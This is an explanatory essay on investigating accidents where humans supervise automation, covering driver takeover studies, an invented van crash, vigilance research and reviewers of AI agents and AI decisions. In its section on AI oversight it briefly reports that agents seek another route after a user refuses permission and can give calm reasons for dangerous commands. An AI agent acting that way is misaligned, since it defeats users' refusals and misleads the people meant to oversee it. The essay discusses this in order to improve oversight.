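Investigators usually have to imagine what a peer would have done. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) measured what drivers did while supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed. The researchers worked at Volvo Cars and recruited other employees who did not develop automated driving. Each participant followed another car around a test track for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. In two of the three experiments, the test car neither braked nor warned the driver. Of the 76 drivers in those two experiments, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle.

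These drivers were better prepared than many car owners. All were told to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, and 60 also had training that covered obstacles the car could not detect. They received reminders if they looked away from the road too much. Thirty also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this did not reduce crashes.

The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle but generally expected the car to deal with it. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) studied the same 76 drives and found that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. They cite an earlier analysis in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

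The rate might be different on a public road, because the track had no other traffic, test leaders sat in the car, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. The sample was also small, so even for drivers like these on the same track, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

The study makes it more believable that George McGee expected his Tesla to brake for the parked vehicle in Key Largo, since such expectations were evidently common even among drivers with explicit training. But it does not excuse him for reaching for his phone, because the Volvo drivers crashed while looking ahead.

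The result also shows that the substitution test is ambiguous. Reason words it in three ways, and a driver who hit the obstacle would pass under two of them.

| Wording | Answer for the Volvo drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston's question: would a comparable person probably have acted differently? | Yes, since 72% avoided the obstacle | Fails |
| Reason's question to peers: could you be sure that you would not have done the same? | Probably not | Passes |
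| Reason's decision tree: could a comparable person make the same error, or has one done so? | Yes, since 21 did | Passes |

Johnston's wording is too strict here. If 28% of drivers fail to avoid an obstacle, a company that relies on them to do so should expect many crashes, even though most drivers succeed. But the tree's wording is very loose, because somebody could make almost any error. Investigators would do better to estimate what share of peers would have failed than to report only a pass or a fail.

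### How many peers an investigator needs

That estimate takes more peers than most inquiries could test. Suppose that ten comparable operators face the same emergency in a simulator and none of them fails. If each has a probability *p* of failing, the chance that all ten succeed is (1 − *p*)^10. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

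(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The true failure rate could therefore be about 26%, close to the rate in the Volvo study. Larger groups narrow the range slowly.

| Peers tested, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A smaller panel is even less informative. If 28% of drivers would hit an obstacle, all five drivers on a panel would avoid it about one time in five. Ten successes are good evidence that most peers would cope, because if half of all peers would fail, ten in a row would succeed only about once in a thousand tries. But ten successes are poor evidence that the operator's error was unusual.

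The substitution test can mislead when lapses are rare. Suppose that an operator who monitors an automated system misses something important in one hour out of every thousand. A company with 200 operators, each working 2,000 hours a year, can expect 200 × 2,000 × 0.001 = 400 lapses a year. Most will do no harm, but one may coincide with an emergency. An investigator who looks only at that hour will conclude that a colleague would almost certainly have noticed the problem, since the chance of a lapse was one in a thousand. Yet about 173 of the 200 operators will have at least one lapse during the year, so the operator in the accident may have been less lucky than the others but no more careless.

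This calculation assumes everyone is equally prone to lapses. Reason points out that some people are consistently more absent-minded than others, so an operator's history is worth checking. But even if all 200 were equally careful, about ten of them would have five or more lapses in the year by chance, and a manager would gain nothing by moving those ten to other jobs.

### Hindsight, shared bad habits and recklessness

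Peers who apply the substitution test usually know how the accident ended, and warning them about hindsight bias does not remove it. Simulators can mislead investigators for the same reason. After Chesley Sullenberger landed his airliner on the Hudson, simulated returns to LaGuardia airport succeeded at first, but the aircraft crashed when testers added a realistic 35 seconds for deciding what to do, according to Psych Safety's *Local Rationality*.

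Investigators can reduce the problem by describing events to peers only up to the decision, asking what they would do next, and mixing the case with others that ended safely. Peers may also be too lenient, especially if they could one day face the same inquiry. Evidence of what people have done is therefore better than opinions about what they would do. The Volvo drivers, for example, did not know that an obstacle was coming. Incident records can also show whether other operators made the same mistake without causing an accident.

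A whole group can drift into a dangerous habit, and then every member passes the test. The dispute over the Vanderbilt nurses' routine overrides raised this problem. A pass means that replacing one person would not end the habit, not that the habit is safe, so the investigator should ask why the organisation tolerated it. Comparing the group with peers at another hospital or company can show whether the habit is local. This defence of the test is weaker if the members know that they are endangering people. If ten mechanics all sign for inspections they have not carried out, each is still responsible for the false signature. The NHS exception for suspected recklessness allows managers to pursue such cases.

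Explaining an action and judging it are separate steps. This answers another objection to local rationality, that it could excuse anyone, even a drunk driver whose decision makes sense to him because he wants to get home and feels able to drive. The reconstruction establishes what the person knew, which can count against them, as Walter Huang's reported doubts about Autopilot did. Investigators should reconstruct managers' decisions in the same way, because judging managers with hindsight would only shift the bias from the operator to them.

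Someone must still decide when an action was reckless. Reason opposes a blanket amnesty, partly because workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules and may be endangered by them. His definition of recklessness is close to the one in Vaught's case, and he stresses that the risk must be both deliberate and unjustifiable. A surgeon knowingly risks a patient's death but is not reckless if the operation is worth the risk. The substitution test is closer to the legal standard for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. But the test is based on what comparable people actually do, and a common practice can still be unreasonable.

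British Airways told flight crews in advance that it would not normally discipline anyone for an incident they reported, unless they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague with the same training and experience would have taken. Reason notes that the number of safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. The promise probably helped, although the reporting scheme began in 1990 and might have grown anyway.

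Even when the rule is clear, the people who apply it may have an interest in the result. Peers may want to protect a colleague, and managers may want to hide their own part in the accident. The NHS requires two departments to apply the tool together, but this is only a partial safeguard because both belong to the same employer.

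## Investigating the interface and the training

Operators form their picture of events mainly from the display in front of them and from what they learned in training. An investigator who treats "the operator erred" as the start of an inquiry therefore needs to examine both. The work has five steps:

1. Use the recorded data to build a table of what the system had detected, what it displayed and what the operator did at each moment.
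2. Compare the time each alert allowed with the time people need to respond.
3. Search earlier records for near misses with the same display.
4. Find the designer's written assumptions about users, and test them on people like the real users.
5. Compare what the operator was taught, practised and had to demonstrate in a test with what the emergency demanded.

The crash below is invented, but the response times used to judge it come from published experiments.

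### A van hits a stationary lorry

A delivery van is driving itself at 90 km/h. It slows for moving traffic but relies on the driver to avoid stationary obstacles. The manufacturer tells drivers that they may look away until a chime sounds, and the delivery company allows them to use a handheld device until then. The van hits a stationary lorry, and the company writes in its first report that the driver "failed to respond to a warning".

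| Time | Distance to lorry | What the system had detected | What it displayed | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 250 m | A stationary object, position uncertain | Green icon | Typed on the device |
| 2 s | 200 m | A vehicle that seemed to be in the van's lane | Grey icon, no sound | Typed on the device |
| 6 s | 100 m | A lorry blocking the lane | Chime and "Take over" | Typed on the device |
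| 7.2 s | 70 m | The same | Chime and "Take over" | Looked up |
| 9 s | 25 m | The same | Chime stopped | Braked fully |
| 10.3 s | 0 m | Collision | | Hit the lorry at 54 km/h |

The company's report is wrong because the driver did respond, looking up 1.2 seconds after the chime and braking fully 1.8 seconds later. The report also omits that, for four seconds after detecting a vehicle in the lane, the system only changed the colour of an icon. The separate columns show this delay, as they did for Uber's late alert in the Tempe crash.

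### How long drivers take to respond

If the van is travelling at 25 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 39 metres, to stop. The chime sounded 100 metres from the lorry, so the driver had to start braking within (100 − 39) ÷ 25, or about 2.4 seconds, but took 3.0 seconds.

The best-known collection of response times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 129 studies and 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time runs from the alert, or from the hazard if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

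| Condition | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| No handheld device | 2.54 s |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s |
| Highly urgent situation | 2.25 s |
| All conditions | 2.72 s |

The van driver was faster than the average for people holding a device and still hit the lorry. However, that average includes less urgent situations, and drivers respond faster when they have to. The highest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The mean for highly urgent situations is just inside the van's limit of 2.4 seconds, but it includes many drivers with free hands. In studies that directly compared drivers holding a device with drivers whose hands were free, holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds.

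An alert that gives the average driver just enough time comes too late for many others. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual takeover times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. They also point out that the data measure how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still steer into the next lane without checking it.

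Other researchers have estimated how much warning drivers need, measured as the time from the alert until the collision if nobody acts. The van's driver had four seconds. According to Zhang and colleagues, Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and colleagues thought ten seemed adequate. A chime at 200 metres would have given the van's driver eight seconds. With the same 3.0-second response, the driver would have stopped 86 metres short of the lorry.

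### Near misses and the designer's assumptions

The icon had turned grey on 60 earlier occasions in the fleet's records. On 54 of them, the driver did nothing while it was grey. In 45 of the 60 cases, the vehicle ahead turned out to be in another lane and the icon went back to green. In the other 15, the chime sounded and the driver stopped in time, but the van was travelling at 50 km/h each time. At that speed, a chime at 100 metres leaves the driver 6.3 seconds to start braking.

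These records change the explanation of the crash. Drivers had learned that a grey icon usually meant nothing, and the chime had worked only because the vans were going slowly. An investigator who looked only for earlier crashes would have found none and might have concluded that the display was safe.

The manufacturer assumes in its safety file that drivers will notice the grey icon within two seconds and brake within 1.5 seconds of the chime. It bases this on a test of eight of its own engineers, who were watching the road and knew that a chime was coming. The investigators repeat the test in a simulator with 30 delivery drivers who are typing on the device and do not know when the chime will sound. Twenty-two take longer than 2.4 seconds to brake. The sample is small, but the result is strong evidence that most such drivers would have crashed.

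A fair test has to reproduce everything that competed for the operator's attention. Boeing's simulations of an MCAS failure did not do this. The test should also include some uneventful drives, so that participants are not just waiting for an emergency.

### What the driver had practised

A signed training record proves that someone attended a course, but not that the course covered the emergency. The investigator needs the lesson plan, the test questions and the details of any practice session.

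| What the crash demanded | Taught | Practised | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the grey icon | One line in the manual | No | No |
| Putting down the device when the chime sounds | Shown in a video | No | One written question |
| Braking within 2.4 seconds at 90 km/h | No | Twice at 50 km/h, after a warning from the instructor | No |

The driver had never rehearsed this failure. The two practice runs may have done harm, because the driver learned from them to expect plenty of time after the chime. Similarly, the Air France 447 co-pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings, but without the fault messages that came with the real failure.

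Practice might have helped the van driver take over sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over one second faster, on average, the second time they did so in an experiment. If the van driver had gained a full second, the van would have stopped 11 metres before the lorry. But the drivers studied repeated the task within the same experiment, so the improvement might not last for months on the road. Moving the chime to 200 metres would give every driver four more seconds, including those who had forgotten the course.

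The same evidence can count against an operator. If the driver had recently passed a realistic test of this emergency, or had turned down the chime's volume, the training and the display would explain much less. The eight drivers who braked in time in the simulator also show that the crash was avoidable. The investigators should still report that the driver braked 3.0 seconds after the chime, along with the fact that the chime allowed only 2.4 seconds and most comparable drivers needed longer than that.

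### The US rule on flight-crew error

The manufacturer could object that the investigators had invented their standard after the crash. Aviation has a published one. A US regulation, 14 CFR 25.1302, covers equipment that airliner crews use from their seats. The current text, in the eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the government's online edition of its regulations, makes these demands:

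- Pilots must have the controls and information they need for their tasks.
- These must be clear, and pilots must be able to use them as quickly and as often as the task requires.
- Pilots must be able to tell what effect their actions have had, if safety depends on it.
- The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene in a way that suits the task.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

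The last requirement covers ordinary slips and misunderstandings, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss a misread display by saying that a careful pilot would have read it correctly. It does not cover poor manual flying, malicious or reckless acts, or anything done under threat of violence.

The rule does not apply to vans, but an investigator can ask the same questions about one. A silent icon is a poor way to warn of something that needs action within seconds, and 2.4 seconds after a chime is hardly enough time for a distracted driver to intervene.

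An advisory circular that the FAA issued with the rule recommends that an automated system's display show pilots what the system is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. The grey icon did not show the driver that the van might hand over control four seconds later. The circular also gives the choice between vertical speed and flight path angle as an example of something pilots must clearly understand when they use a control. That choice probably confused the crew near Strasbourg.

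Removing the flight director's bars when their data are invalid, as the circular suggests, does not guarantee a good display. On Air France 447 the bars disappeared but came back in a mode that directed a climb.

Many aircraft in service never had to meet the rule. Europe adopted it in 2006 and the United States in 2013. According to the FAA notice that introduced the US version, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), a manufacturer that modifies an older aircraft may not have to comply if the change is not significant or compliance would be impractical. The equipment maker Garmin commented that most certification projects were changes to existing aircraft. An investigator can still compare an older design with the rule, but should not suggest that the manufacturer broke it.

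The rule also leaves a gap between design and training. Manufacturers may assume that a trained crew will use the equipment, but the aircraft maker Cessna told the FAA that manufacturers nearly always seek certification before regulators accept a training programme. The agency replied that manufacturers need only document novel, complex or highly integrated features, and new assumptions that could affect training time or procedures. An investigator should ask for that document and check whether the airline ever provided the training the manufacturer assumed.

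### HFACS and the criticism that it relabels blame

Investigators who want to compare many accidents need common categories. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) proposed a set of them in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, known as HFACS, which the US Navy was the first to use. They argued that most accident databases were not based on a theory of human error, which made it hard to identify useful remedies. HFACS builds on James Reason's model, in which accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation line up.

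HFACS has four levels, and an analyst could apply them to the van crash like this:

| Level | Possible entry for the van crash |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The driver braked late |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The driver was distracted by the device |
| Unsafe supervision | The training did not cover the emergency |
| Organisational influences | The company let drivers type while the van drove itself |

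The upper levels of HFACS prompt investigators to look beyond the operator. Because an analyst can record several factors for one accident, HFACS is more informative than a database that allows a single cause. According to the introductory article *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, the system's purpose is to understand the underlying causes, not to attribute blame.

Critics object that phrases such as "attention failure" relabel blame. The phrase sounds more scientific than "the driver was careless", but it doesn't explain why the driver was looking at the device or why the icon made no sound. Similarly, "inadequate supervision" can shift the blame to a manager without explaining the manager's decision.

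This criticism is fair for an investigation that ends with the coding. It has less force if the investigator has already examined the display and the training and uses HFACS only to classify the results. But an analyst who codes old reports cannot recover what the original investigators never examined. If they never asked about the grey icon, the database will list another driver as distracted.

### How investigators influence their own findings

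Investigators' methods and backgrounds also affect which causes they find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals, all of which described accidents as the result of several chains of cause and effect combining. They argue that the causes an investigator finds reflect such assumptions, and that each cause then tends to become a specific problem to fix. An investigator whose manual covers rule-breaking but not alert times is likely to recommend a reminder to drivers. The study examined only manuals, which investigators may not follow closely.

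In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) coded the causes in 35 railway accident reports from the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries. Most of the causes concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of staff. Company management, regulators and government received much less attention. They also interviewed two investigators from each board and found that investigators tended to concentrate on their own areas of expertise. A team of former drivers may therefore see mainly driving errors, which is a reason to include someone who understands displays and someone who understands training.

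More time and more investigators do not necessarily widen an inquiry. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares three reports on the death of a heart patient in a Swedish hospital in 2010. Staff had moved the patient to another intensive care unit because of a bed shortage, and a nurse found the patient lifeless during the night.

| Investigator | Time taken | Length of report |
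|---|---|---|
| The hospital | 4 months | 14 pages |
| The health regulator | 24 months | 18 pages |
| The national accident investigation authority | 33 months | 81 pages |

Wrigstad and colleagues had hoped that organisations with different purposes would produce different explanations, but all three blamed departures from normal practice that were close to the death in time and place. The study covered only one death, and local causes may really have mattered most in that case. Wrigstad and colleagues also read the reports already believing that causes lie at every level of a system, so the principle that people find what they look for applies to them too.

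Lack of resources may be another reason. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, who considered their staffing rather scarce and differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents. It also found that they made too little use of existing risk analyses, where an investigator would expect to find a designer's assumptions about users. *Identifying 'Investigative Blind Spots'*, by Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson, describes organisational obstacles of this kind and warns that when investigators' real work differs from what their organisation imagines, the safety it achieves may differ from what it aims for.

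### Missing data, interested parties and hindsight about designers

The procedure depends on records that the manufacturer often controls. Without the van's data, the investigators would know that the chime sounded but not that the system had detected a vehicle four seconds earlier. Cedergren and Petersen note that, according to Rasmussen, investigators also stop looking for causes when information runs out. A manufacturer that withholds its records can therefore leave the driver as the last cause anyone can establish. Investigators should secure the raw data early, ask for records of every earlier alert, and state in the report what they did not receive.

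Investigators also need the manufacturer's engineers to interpret the data, and those engineers have an interest in the result. The delivery company and the drivers' union have an interest too. The company may prefer to blame the display, and the union may prefer to blame both companies. Investigators can consult all of them but should choose the test conditions and participants themselves.

Hindsight can bias judgments of designers as much as judgments of operators. The FAA acknowledges in its circular that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error or all the sequences of events it might be part of. It also warns against adding too many protections, because crews may bypass those that become a nuisance.

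A chime every time a van first detected something could cause too many false alarms, even though it seems obvious after the crash that this van should have sounded one at that point, at 250 metres. Suppose the fleet had made 12,000 such detections during the period that included the 60 grey icons, and only 15 were vehicles blocking the lane. A chime at every detection would have sounded 800 times for each blocking vehicle, and drivers would soon have ignored it. A chime whenever the icon turned grey would have sounded only four times for each blocking vehicle.

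It would therefore be unfair to criticise the designers for not sounding the chime at 250 metres, but reasonable to ask why they waited until 100. Their reliance on the grey icon is harder to defend. Drivers had not responded to it in 54 of the 60 cases recorded before the crash, and the manufacturer could have found this out by checking the fleet's records.

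## Investigating the oversight role the human was given

The van driver in the last example had little to do for most of the journey and then had to brake within seconds. An oversight role like this is the job of watching an automated system and stepping in when needed, with the time, information and authority the person is given to do it. Investigators should examine the role as well as the display and the training, because companies sometimes create oversight roles that hardly anyone could perform well.

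### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator may have to watch the automation all day and take over when it fails, which is usually when the work is hardest.

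Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. Taking over also requires knowing what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to learn this, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people, an operator told to check its decisions as it makes them has been given what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

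She did not want to remove people from the plant. She suggested letting operators control it by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them simulator practice instead. She thought a process that could fail within seconds needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it without one if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely deal with a fault. Her paper is based on earlier studies rather than an experiment, but the Air France 447 crash fits her argument well, since neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

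### Vigilance and complacency

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signs of German submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer on a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found a similar decline, at least half of which occurred in the first 15 minutes.

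In three sets of results reproduced in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), people detected about 67% to 85% of the targets at the start of a long watch and about 50% to 75% at the end. Bainbridge therefore overstated the evidence in citing Mackworth's work for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. But a company that relies on a person to notice every fault has a problem from the start of the watch, because people miss some targets even then.

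Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Employers who only tell their staff to stay alert therefore do very little to prevent the decline. Psychologists still disagree about whether observers get worse at recognising targets, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones or stop looking. A monitor who reported nothing may have seen something and doubted it, particularly if the employer penalised false alarms.

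People also detect a smaller proportion of targets when targets are rare, as Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) found when they varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2% to 36%. Making an automated system more reliable can therefore make its remaining faults harder for a person to notice.

Automation complacency has a somewhat different cause. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did manual flying tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied, but they did well when monitoring was their only task. Checking a reliable system less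 often can be sensible when other work needs doing. Investigators should therefore ask who gave one person both jobs. Uber did this when it removed the second operator from its test cars.

### People who supervise AI

People who supervise AI agents often have too much to look at, unlike Mackworth's observers, who had too little. Agents may ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users have to do their own work, grant permissions and foresee harm at the same time. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, though they say the evidence for agents is still emerging.

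*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script. The study cannot show how often review prevents damage, because people are less likely to report damage that was prevented.

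Even people who consider a suggestion may not be able to tell whether it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on questions about which an AI had low confidence. In one condition, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The questions were hard (the AI had answered 76 of the 122 incorrectly), so reviewers might do better on easier ones.

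### Questions for the investigator

These findings suggest what to ask about an oversight role, and which records could provide the answers.

| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Did the person have the necessary information? | A copy of the screen at the moment of the decision |
| Was there enough time? | The times of each request and response |
| Did the person have the skill? | Recent practice in doing the task without the system |
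| Did the person have the authority? | Rules on who may stop the system, and tests of whether it stops |
| Was the workload manageable? | The number of cases waiting, other duties and breaks |
| How often was intervention needed? | Counts of faults, alerts and refusals per shift |
| What happened to people who intervened? | Output targets, appraisals and decisions that managers reversed |
| Who chose a human as the safeguard, and on what evidence? | Design documents and trials with realistic users |

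The answers may count against the operator. Someone who ignored a clear warning, despite having plenty of time and the power to stop the system, can fairly be criticised.

Formal authority to intervene may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user refuses permission. An investigator therefore needs to check whether a refusal stopped the action. Managers can also discourage intervention. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. They may have been practising skills they would need in an emergency, but an accident report could easily have treated this as misconduct.

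The last question in the table matters most because it concerns people who had months to think about the role. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other, so a company cannot tell from accuracy alone how many reviewers it needs.

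### What logs can show

If a log entry records only an approval and its time, investigators can't tell from it what the reviewer saw or how closely they checked the request. A more useful log would record the request as the reviewer saw it, any warning shown, how long the request was open, which documents the reviewer opened and how many other requests were waiting.

Unless investigators check what the screen showed, they can blame someone for approving a request that never appeared on it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs AI agents, warns that if the software tracks only one "current request", a user's answer can go to a different request from the one displayed. Giving each request its own number prevents this. The guide also recommends displaying the software's own warning before the agent's explanation, because an agent can give a calm reason for a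 dangerous command. Many existing prompts provide much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some contain only the question "Allow this action?" with no context.

Logs are more reliable evidence of what a person could not have known than of what they were thinking. Bainbridge observed that making operators write down readings does not ensure attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which asked users how they oversee AI, found that no single behaviour consistently indicated good or bad oversight. Approval times are also hard to interpret, because an expert may approve quickly and a delay may only mean that the person had left the desk.

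### A review queue

Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims, and a reviewer must approve every decision. The numbers here are invented. The reviewer receives 120 cases an hour, or one every 30 seconds. The AI gets 5% of them wrong, or six an hour. A proper check takes three minutes, so the reviewer can check only 20 cases an hour and has to approve the other 100 almost unread. 60% of the errors are visible in the on-screen summary, and the rest only in the full file. In a proper check, the reviewer notices 90% of the errors visible in the material available.

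If the reviewer picks cases at random, the share of errors caught is:

(30 ÷ 180) × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.09, or 9%

About 5.5 of the six errors each hour therefore go through with the reviewer's approval. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors caught per hour | Share of the six errors |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 120 cases, summaries | 0.5 | 9% |
| One reviewer, 120 cases, full files | 0.9 | 15% |
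| Six reviewers, 20 cases each, summaries | 3.2 | 54% |
| Six reviewers, 20 cases each, full files | 5.4 | 90% |
| One reviewer, 20 flagged cases, full files | 3.6 | 60% |

Replacing the reviewer would achieve very little. Under the first arrangement, even someone who noticed every visible error would catch only 10% of errors, because the time allowed and the summary provided limit what any reviewer can catch. The same calculation applies to senior engineers who have to approve AI-assisted code, as Amazon reportedly required.

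The last row assumes that the AI flags its 20 most doubtful cases and that these include four of the six errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours a similar approach, in which only high-impact or uncertain actions go to a reviewer. This makes much better use of one person's time, but nobody checks the other 100 cases, so two errors an hour go through unseen. The approach would also fail if the AI were confident about most of its errors.

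If one of the missed errors harmed a customer, the reviewer could look careless for missing a mistake that a three-minute check would have revealed, even though giving every case three minutes would have left 100 undone each hour. The investigator should find out how the insurer treated anyone who worked at that pace. Reviewers might catch more errors than the calculation suggests by choosing suspicious-looking cases to check. The reviewer would be easier to fault if the log showed that they approved the case in two seconds when the queue was nearly empty.

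*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls it "meaningless" to approve AI-written work without understanding it. Such approval is in one respect worse than meaningless, because the insurer could cite it in its defence, as UnitedHealth cited its human reviewers.

### Oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

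Article 14 therefore covers the information and authority in the investigator's table, and puts the duty on the provider. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum workload. It does require that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system, but Mackworth's results give little reason to expect that awareness alone will keep people attentive.

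These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Article 14*, another online edition. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. Until the relevant date, investigators can use Article 14 as a benchmark but cannot treat a failure to meet it as a breach.

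Once the rules apply, they could also hurt overseers. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* expects that if a system causes harm, the extent to which the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. A provider could demand a careful check of every case, leave the customer to set a pace that makes this impossible, and then point to its instructions when harm occurs, much as Tesla pointed to a manual that its driver had never read.

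Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car is a "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself, and is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. A company answers to the regulator for the car's driving instead. Users are therefore not punished for failing at a monitoring job they no longer have. They must still take over when the car demands it, and they lose the immunity if the time allowed for this runs out. Whether this is fair depends on the length of the warning, because a distracted person who gets only a few seconds could become liable just when they are least able to drive. Users also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity does not cover drivers using assistance systems such as Autopilot.

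Some legal scholars doubt that requiring human oversight makes automated decisions safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before using a system. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what that person is for. A human who is there to correct errors needs different support from one who explains decisions to the people affected, and some are there mainly to take the blame. They want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system.

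The vigilance experiments and the review queue support both criticisms. Green's demand for evidence is also practical, because the insurer could plant known errors in the queue and count how many its reviewers caught. But his objection applies less to a role that a company has tested and staffed properly.

### The case for a named human

There are still good reasons to make a particular person responsible. As Elish acknowledges, a machine cannot answer for what it did, and if a whole organisation is responsible, each employee can assume someone else is dealing with a problem. Accountability may also make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy.

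People can also deal with situations that designers did not foresee. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that specialists too often treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though most of their solutions depend on people's ability to adapt. The Lion Air crew who landed safely with a faulty sensor had never heard of MCAS, and they would probably have died if a rule had forbidden them to switch off the trim motor.

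However, the named person needs enough power to oversee the system effectively. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that operators can keep formal responsibility after losing any practical way to interrupt a system or disagree with it. In the insurer's case, the reviewer can answer for how carefully they checked the 20 cases they had time for, but the manager who decided to send them 120 an hour should answer for the 100 they had no time to check.
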